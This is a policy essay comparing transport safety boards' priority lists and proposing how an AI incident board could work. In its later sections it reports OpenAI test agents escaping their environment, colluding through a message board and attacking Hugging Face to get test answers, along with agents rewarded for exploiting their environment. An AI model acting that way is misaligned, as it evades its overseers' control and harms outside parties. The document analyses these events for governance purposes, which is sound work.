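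The Board put missed signals on the Watchlist in 2012 and recommended automatic train control the following year. In 2022 Transport Canada announced that it would require automatic train control on the highest-risk routes. By October 2025 Transport Canada had not finished assessing those routes or drafting the regulations, according to the TSB's *Not following signal indications* (2025). In July 2026 the Board lowered its rating of the department's response to Unsatisfactory because there was still no detailed plan or clear timetable. Marier told The Safety Mag that the department seemed to have moved away from its 2030 deadline.

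The TSB recorded 303 missed signals between 2019 and mid-2025, or about 47 a year. Johnston had put the average since 2002 at 11 a year. Better reporting or a broader definition could explain some of the difference, but there is no sign that the problem has shrunk.

Cost and difficulty probably explain much of why one issue left the list and the other stayed. The railways needed only about a year to write new switching rules and put them into effect. Automatic train control requires new equipment across a large network, and the parking brakes, the unfinished part of the runaway issue, also require new equipment. The FAA's rules for charter operators followed the same pattern.

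### Canada's results

According to *Transportation Safety Board of Canada releases 2018-19 Annual Report*, the agency rated 81.5 percent of the responses to its recommendations since 1990 as Fully Satisfactory. The figure was 84.5 percent in 2021 and 84 percent in 2026. Over those seven years, the number of outstanding recommendations fell from 102 to 78. Like the NTSB's overall acceptance rate, these figures are of very little use for judging the list itself.

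The results for aviation were poor at first. Four years after the launch, regulators and industry had implemented 61 percent of the TSB's aviation recommendations, according to the TSB's *Reassessing outstanding safety recommendations to ensure accountability* (2014). Thirty-two were unresolved, and the Board had classed six of those as "dormant" because it expected no action from the regulator.

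One figure covers only the Watchlist. In a social media post shortly before the 2025 edition, TSB (2025) said that it had issued 43 recommendations relating to the list and that 32 were still active, which would mean only about a quarter had closed. However, the 43 can't include every recommendation on a listed subject, because the TSB has issued 55 on fishing vessels alone. If the TSB counted only recommendations on issues then on the list, it left out those on issues already removed as solved, and the figure understates the share that closed.

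Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of the Watchlist. Johnston concluded in 2013 that it had encouraged useful discussion and change, but he worked for the agency that ran it.

### The Chemical Safety Board

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates chemical accidents and had only about 40 staff in 2017. It borrowed the phrase "Most Wanted" from the NTSB for its Most Wanted Chemical Safety Improvements Program, and later called its priorities "Drivers of Critical Chemical Safety Change". It had five priorities in 2017, according to Control Global (2017), including a combustible dust standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator.

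After a fire at a Chevron refinery in California in 2012, the CSB added reform of the federal process safety rules, which govern how plants control hazardous chemicals, to its priority list. It praised California for changing its own laws and regulations, ISHN reported. The CSB also complained that OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had not addressed several important recommendations. The CSB's *Modernize U.S. Process Safety Management Regulations*, a fact sheet for the priority list, says that the federal rules had changed little since the 1990s. California's response is weak evidence that the list has influence, since the fire had given the state its own reason to act.

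The CSB's published results cover all its recommendations. A board member cited a compliance rate of 78.8 percent in 2017. By August 2026 the CSB had closed 927 of its 1,054 recommendations, or 88 percent, including some that were not adopted.

### New Zealand's Watchlist

TAIC covers aviation, shipping and rail, and publishes a new Watchlist every two years. Its *Watchlist* (2026), published on October 19, has five items: trains passing stop signals, recreational boating, track worker safety, level crossings, and technology for tracking and locating vehicles. Recreational boating has been on the list since 2015.

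The commission sometimes explains why it has removed an item. When it dropped navigation in pilotage waters, where local pilots guide ships, it credited five years of work by the maritime regulator, the pilots' association and a port safety programme (TAIC, 2024). Such an explanation is less useful to a regulator than a condition for removal announced in advance.

In September 2026 New Zealand's Parliament required everyone on a recreational boat of six metres or less to wear a lifejacket while under way. TAIC welcomed the law but did not credit the Watchlist. It recalled its investigation of a 2021 capsize near Auckland, in which three people died and nobody aboard had been wearing a lifejacket. The 2024 list had called for rules to deter people from boating while impaired and to make skippers show that they could operate a boat safely. Parliament acted on a listed subject after 11 years,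 but not on either of those requests.

### How the four lists differ

| Board | Legal duty to reply | How an issue leaves the list | Number of items | Does the board name who is failing to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Secretary of Transportation, within 90 days | Usually no condition set in advance | 18 in 1990, ten from 2011 | Yes, mainly in separate progress reviews |
| TSB | Federal ministers, within 90 days | General criteria, and conditions for each issue | Eight | Yes, usually Transport Canada |
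| CSB | EPA and the Secretary of Labor, within 180 days under the Clean Air Act | Unclear | Five in 2017 | Yes, OSHA and EPA |
| TAIC | Unclear | Sometimes explained afterwards | Five | Sometimes |

The duty to reply puts an answer on the record, but it doesn't appear to get expensive recommendations adopted. Transport Canada says it always replies within the legal time limit. In some replies, it has refused a recommendation on fishing vessels and promised action on train control without a clear timetable.

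Naming the regulator has not brought quick results either. The TSB can do this more easily than the NTSB could, because most of its recommendations go to one department, Transport Canada. The TSB's *Regulatory Surveillance* (2025) criticises the department's inspections of aircraft operators, ships and railways. One example is the *Ingenika*, a tug that sank in 2021 after more than 50 years in operation with no record of an inspection by the department. In March 2025, the TSB rated the department's response to its recommendation on air surveillance Unsatisfactory, nearly nine years after making the recommendation.

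The effect of a list's length is hard to judge because no board has compared results from longer and shorter lists. The other three lists have fewer items than the NTSB's, but the items can be just as broad. "Fatigue management" is as broad a heading in Canada as it was in the United States.

The most useful difference between the lists seems to be the conditions for removing an issue. These set out what Transport Canada had to achieve on runaway trains and helped the Board reject an early claim of success. But this is a single case, and equally clear conditions have not led to automatic train control. The boards also work in different industries and mostly report their own results, so differences in adoption could have many causes besides the design of the lists.

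Train control allows the closest comparison, because the American, Canadian and New Zealand boards have all listed the danger of trains running past signals. Of the three countries, only the United States requires automatic train control, because Congress ordered it. Canadian railways must use it when they run trains in the United States, but not in Canada.

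## What an AI safety board could take from the list

The United States has no agency that investigates AI failures the way the NTSB investigates crashes. Researchers and legislators have proposed several, some of them after AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers in July 2026. The proposals focus on how investigators would get evidence and include much less about how they would get anyone to act on their findings. The NTSB created its list because it had trouble getting others to act on its recommendations.

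### Proposals for an AI investigator

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its models. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, explain that OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability with some of its usual safety filters turned off. The agents escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Jackson and Ford (2026) write in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, found that about 1,200 agents had cooperated through a message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

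In September 2026 Arnold and Llerena proposed a federal investigator for serious AI incidents, modelled on the NTSB. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, the agency could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It would open an investigation only after a clearly defined trigger, and the law would protect some confidential information. As far as the two knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. The NTSB doesn't need consent, because the U.S. Code lets it subpoena witnesses and evidence.

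CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already recommended an independent agency that would find the root causes of significant AI incidents and issue safety recommendations. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) goes further than either plan. It would give a government agency access to all the information it needed and make that agency a regulator as well as an investigator, since AI providers would have to carry out the security changes it recommended.

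Congress has considered weaker versions. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, would create an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop best practices and tests for dangerous capabilities. Reporting incidents to NIST would be voluntary, but developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a powerful new model at least 21 days before releasing it or face fines of at least $100,000 a day.

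In November 2026 a bipartisan group of lawmakers proposed a review board for cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). States could also investigate such incidents. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework that the Aspen Policy Academy, a training programme, wrote for a Utah state office.

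An AI investigator would need the power to compel evidence, since a developer can withhold or delete most of the records of a failure. But good evidence makes a recommendation more credible without reducing the cost of adopting it. The NTSB could compel evidence throughout the list's existence and still waited decades for railroads to adopt automatic train control.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

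The nearest precedent for an AI board, the Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), lasted less than three years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set it up in February 2022 and modeled it on the NTSB. Its members came from government and private companies. Gizmodo reported that they reviewed the Log4Shell flaw in widely used software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and a 2023 break-in to Microsoft Exchange mailboxes.

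The CSRB had no subpoena power, but its Microsoft review had some effect. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft sells a great deal of software to the federal government, so it had a commercial reason to cooperate that an AI developer might not have.

On his first full day back in office in January 2025, President Trump dismissed all 15 advisory members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, according to Krebs on Security (2025). They were investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. In Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), one dismissed member said the board had needed a few years to settle how it ran investigations, and a former member expected any replacements to start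 from scratch. Brookings concluded that the decision had derailed the Salt Typhoon investigation. Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump* reported that Warner and other senators later asked DHS to re-establish the board.

The NTSB's usual target for carrying out a recommendation is three to five years. By that standard, the CSRB was gone before many of its recommendations were due, and nobody was left to keep asking about them. A Most Wanted List needs an organisation that lasts long enough to keep repeating its recommendations.

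### Objections to an AI board

Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to investigations that concentrate on how a model behaved. They think these could help a company defend itself by drawing attention away from the test's design and management's decisions. OpenAI's own review partly supports them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. In one case, an agent copied the answer from a program it was supposed to recreate and was rewarded for success.

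This is a good argument for a broad investigation, but a weaker one against having an investigator. The NTSB routinely examines management and regulators as well as the machine that failed. If the law kept an AI board's reports out of damages suits, as it does the NTSB's, companies might cooperate more readily, but people they had harmed would lose useful evidence.

A dramatic incident could also lead to the wrong remedy. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. A single high-profile helicopter crash similarly led the NTSB to put fuel systems on its list after they had scored well below the pass mark.

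At a House hearing on December 2, 2026, subcommittee members suggested that existing law might be enough without new rules, White reported in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. Johnson (2026) reported in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that Republicans complained federal agencies were not enforcing the laws they already had. By November, Nguyen and colleagues could also list inquiries by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and individual attorneys general in four states.

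Most of those inquiries are looking for violations of the law, and a company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to disclose as little as possible. *Beyond Training* (2026) makes the related argument that operators, regulators and investigators should be kept separate, because otherwise operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. This is a strong case for an independent investigator, but it doesn't yet justify giving that investigator a list.

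### Who would receive the recommendations

The FAA can turn the NTSB's recommendations into rules, but the United States has no equivalent agency for AI. The closest federal body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It describes itself as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government, according to Tech Policy Press. An executive order of June 2026 set up more pre-release testing, which is also voluntary, according to the law firm King & Spalding. CAISI could adopt a recommendation about its own tests, but it couldn't impose one on a developer.

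The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. A board could recommend changes to those standards, and the auditors could check whether the companies had adopted them. This would depend on the companies staying in the accord.

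Leading AI companies have also proposed a self-regulatory body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which the securities industry oversees its own brokers. The White House was reportedly reviewing such a plan in August 2026 (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026, *Lawfare Daily*). If the plan goes ahead, the new body could become the main recipient of an AI safety board's recommendations, and it would have to enforce them against the companies that proposed it.

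For now, three states are the strongest recipients for an AI safety board's recommendations. California's SB 53 requires developers to report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

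Three states are much easier to lobby than 51 jurisdictions. A state law on AI may also reach further than a state law on seat belts, because a developer usually runs the same model everywhere and is unlikely to keep a separate safety process for each state. However, Congress could override the state laws, and few recipients of the board's recommendations would then have the power to order developers to act.

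A US board could also write to foreign regulators, as the NTSB does. It could raise a gap in European law that *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies. The law requires providers to investigate serious incidents, but providers of AI systems have no specific duty to report what they found.

Regulators told GAO that the NTSB's list had not influenced them, and most of the federal bodies that might receive an AI board's recommendations have less power than those regulators did. An AI board should therefore expect most of its results to come from companies and legislatures.

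### Grades and public pressure on companies

The best-known public grading of AI developers is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A panel of experts gives each company a letter grade. In the first edition, in December 2024, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C. A year later, OpenAI had risen from a D+ to tie with Anthropic for the highest grade, a C+.

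The grades are weak evidence that grading works. The institute changed its criteria between editions, and California passed SB 53 in the same period, which gave developers a separate reason to publish safety policies. No study appears to have tested whether a grade led a company to change anything.

Safety ratings probably influenced carmakers, which could advertise a good one. It is much less clear whether customers choose AI products by their safety grades. A company that receives an overall grade of C+ also can't learn from it what to do or by when, and the NTSB's broad headings after 2011 had the same weakness.

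Pressure after the Hugging Face incident was more specific, and it got a result. Within days, executives at other AI companies were demanding more details from OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI promised a technical report. METR and Redwood published their findings on August 26, 36 days after OpenAI's disclosure, while the NTSB took about a year to investigate the Washington collision. METR and Redwood's findings were embarrassing for OpenAI. One of its teams had noticed an agent using a message board in late May, and the company missed several later chances to detect the activity.

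But OpenAI decided what the investigators could see. Jackson and Ford called the limits of the investigation "terrifying", and Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the restrictions, according to TechSpot. Arnold concluded in a statement from the Institute for Law & AI that voluntary company reports "have proven insufficient." Public pressure can get a company to disclose more than it would like, but the company may still leave out the most damaging information.

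### Whether AI incidents move legislators

Before 2026, some AI security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", according to Fortune (2026). The 1979 accident at that nuclear plant killed nobody directly but changed American nuclear regulation. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that the Hugging Face breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences.

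Congress responded quickly at first, with members introducing two bipartisan bills two days after OpenAI's disclosure (UVA Darden, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026). The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to report incidents and keep the ability to shut down their models, and would let DHS order a shutdown (Politico, *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would require risk management, independent audits and incident reports. Its sponsors had released a broader draft in June, so they had a text ready when the incident happened.

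Outside groups also used the incident to push for action. A coalition asked the Trump administration for an independent investigation, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Public Citizen's open letter, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asked Congress to open its own investigation and consider stronger safeguards.

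The bills then slowed down. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed in committee but none had reached the House floor. In November, 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus and cited the breach as a reason. Seven of them were Republicans, which *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) described as notable given the White House's opposition to AI regulation.

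Congress has gone less than five months without passing a law, which is weak evidence that AI incidents can't prompt it to act. It acted quickly after the Chatsworth crash, but it had already done most of the work on that bill. It was still deadlocked 18 months after the Washington collision, when Jennifer Homendy urged members to settle their differences (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

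Still, AI incidents so far have differed from crashes in ways that matter for legislation. No group of bereaved families has lobbied Congress about the Hugging Face breach. A plane crash is public from the moment it happens, whereas Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. If OpenAI had said nothing, Congress might not have known there was an AI developer to question. A board would therefore need compulsory incident reports before it had much to put on a list.

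A negotiation can also start without an incident. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on an AI safety bill in September, LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. People familiar with the talks said that an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely motivated the bill.

An AI board could help most by having specific measures ready and checking bills against them. The NTSB did this in 2026 without a list. That February, it publicly told Congress that the House's ALERT Act would not fully carry out the agency's recommendations on the Washington collision. Committee leaders met with the NTSB over several weeks and accepted its technical help, according to *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026). The House then passed a revised bill.

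### How quickly a recommendation could go out of date

METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need, counts a task length as within reach if the model succeeds half the time, and uses mostly software tasks. The closed aviation recommendations in Roggow's study took a mean of 1,381 days. At METR's rate:

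1,381 days ÷ about 110 days per doubling ≈ 12.6 doublings, or growth of about 6,000 times

In November, the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. Growth of 6,000 times would take that to more than 80 years of full-time work. Few trends continue through 12 doublings, so this is not a sensible forecast, but it shows how poorly the transport timetable suits AI. The 90 days the NTSB allows for a reply is most of one doubling period, and a year-long investigation would span more than three. A recommendation about what one model can do could therefore be irrelevant before anyone answered it.

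The length of software tasks does not measure harm, so the calculation does not show that AI will become 6,000 times more dangerous. It also does not show that AI recommendations would take 1,381 days, because aviation recommendations often need a federal rule or new equipment in thousands of aircraft, while a developer can change its own test procedure in days.

Some recommendations should also apply long after the models that prompted them are retired. For example, a developer should keep records of what its agents did, whether those agents can work for an hour or a month. A board could therefore write recommendations about developers' practices instead of particular models. It could also issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation, as the NTSB did after the Mutiny Bay seaplane crash.

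### Whether the board could criticise the government

On May 5, 2025, the White House removed NTSB member Alvin Brown by email, effective immediately. The email gave no reason, although the law allows the President to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Brown, who had been the agency's vice chairman, sued. He later added a claim of racial discrimination, and the administration argued that the legal protection against removal was unconstitutional, according to Fortune (2025).

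The courts have sided with the administration so far. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned the President's power to remove officials. On October 31, a federal judge applied that decision to Brown and dismissed his case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. The judge held that NTSB members exercise executive power, so Congress cannot protect them from removal by the President. The judge also rejected Brown's discrimination claim but left him free to bring it again. By then, the Senate had confirmed his replacement.

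The U.S. Code still describes the NTSB as "an independent establishment", but unless a higher court disagrees, the President can dismiss its members at will. That power has not stopped the agency from criticising the government, as it did in 2026 over the Washington collision. There is also no evidence that the White House removed Brown because of any criticism.

An AI board would be more exposed. AI is a major presidential policy, unlike helicopter routes near one airport, and a board might have to conclude that the White House's own accord was too weak. Members who knew that the President could dismiss them might soften or omit that finding, and outsiders would have no way to tell. *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), whose author had worked with two other DHS committees, predicted that the 2025 dismissals would produce committees that told the department what it wanted to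 hear.

Stronger protection in an AI board's statute probably wouldn't stop the President from dismissing its members, because a board that could subpoena companies would look at least as executive as the NTSB. Congress could instead place the investigators in the legislative branch, like GAO, whose head the President cannot dismiss alone. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out executive functions, so these investigators might depend on congressional committees for subpoenas.

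A more modest protection is to make the board's work hard to stop quietly. The NTSB kept going after it lost a member because it had a statute and about 400 staff. The CSRB had no such statute, and its work ended when its members left. A law could require an AI board's staff to publish every recommendation and every reply by a fixed date, even if the board had too few members to vote. A president could still dismiss the members, but the public would see which recommendations remained unanswered.

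Warner's bill offers less protection than this. Officials such as the Secretary of Commerce and the head of the National Security Agency would choose the AI Risk Board's members, some of whom could come from AI developers. That may be reasonable for a body that writes best practices, but it is a poor arrangement for one that has to criticise those agencies and companies.

### A design for an AI list

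The design below assumes that Congress has created a board with subpoena power and mandatory incident reporting. Every feature is partly conjecture, because no study shows that listing sped up adoption, even in transport. The last column gives the main guess in each feature.

| Feature | Proposed rule | Finding from transport | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | At most ten, each a specific action | In 2019 ten headings covered 267 recommendations, and only 13 percent closed in about a year | Ten is a workable number; no board has compared lists of different lengths |
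| Named recipients | One company or agency per item | A recommendation to the states stayed open until all 51 recipients had acted | Companies will respond to being named more than regulators did |
| Deadlines | A reply within 30 days, and a date for action normally within six months | The FAA's first replies lacked a timetable for 24 of 29 listed recommendations | Developers can make most changes in six months |
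| Duty to reply | The recipient must publicly accept or refuse, with reasons and a timetable | In the United States and Canada, a duty to reply produced answers but not expensive changes | A public refusal will cost a company more than it costs an agency |
| Removal | The board publishes a condition in advance, and an outside auditor checks it | Canada's condition on runaway trains helped its board reject an early claim of success | The auditors will be independent of the companies that pay them |
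| Records | Staff record when they issued, listed and closed each item, and when the recipient acted | The FAA acted on one request within three days, but the NTSB closed it only after 129 | Staff can keep accurate records while working this quickly |

An entry might ask a named developer to keep every message its agents exchange during tests of hacking ability, and to check those messages daily for signs of cooperation. The board could remove the entry after an auditor planted ten suspicious messages and the developer's staff found at least nine within 24 hours. The auditor would repeat the test every six months, because more capable agents may get better at hiding their messages. These numbers are invented, but a condition like this would be harder to satisfy with a promise or policy document than the NTSB's runway recommendations were.

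Unlike the NTSB, the board should also publish a rough estimate of what each item would cost and what harm it might prevent. These estimates would be very uncertain, but making them would at least force the board to consider whether a request was reasonable. A recipient could propose a cheaper alternative, as recipients of NTSB recommendations can.

If a recipient refuses or misses its deadline, the board would mark the item as refused and send draft legislation to Congress and to the states that regulate AI. Laws spread train control, rules on crew hours and the 0.08 alcohol limit after years of transport safety recommendations had failed. Every item would expire after a year unless the board explained why it still mattered, so that the list didn't fill up with requests about obsolete systems.

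To find out whether the list worked, the board would choose some of its items by lottery. Twice a year, staff would put together ten pairs of suitable recommendations, matched by recipient and type of action. They would draw one from each pair for the list and pursue the other through ordinary letters. Urgent recommendations would stay out of the lottery, and the board would campaign for them separately.

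One round would not be enough to show whether listing an item makes adoption more likely. If recipients adopted seven of the ten listed items and three of the ten unlisted ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18 percent of the time. If the same rates held for three rounds, the totals would be 21 of 30 and nine of 30, and that probability would fall below 1 percent. If recipients had six months to act on each round, three rounds would take 18 months. Some companies might adopt an unlisted item while dealing with a listed one, which would make the list look less effective than it was. If no difference were visible after several rounds, the board could drop the list and put the staff time into investigations or draft legislation.
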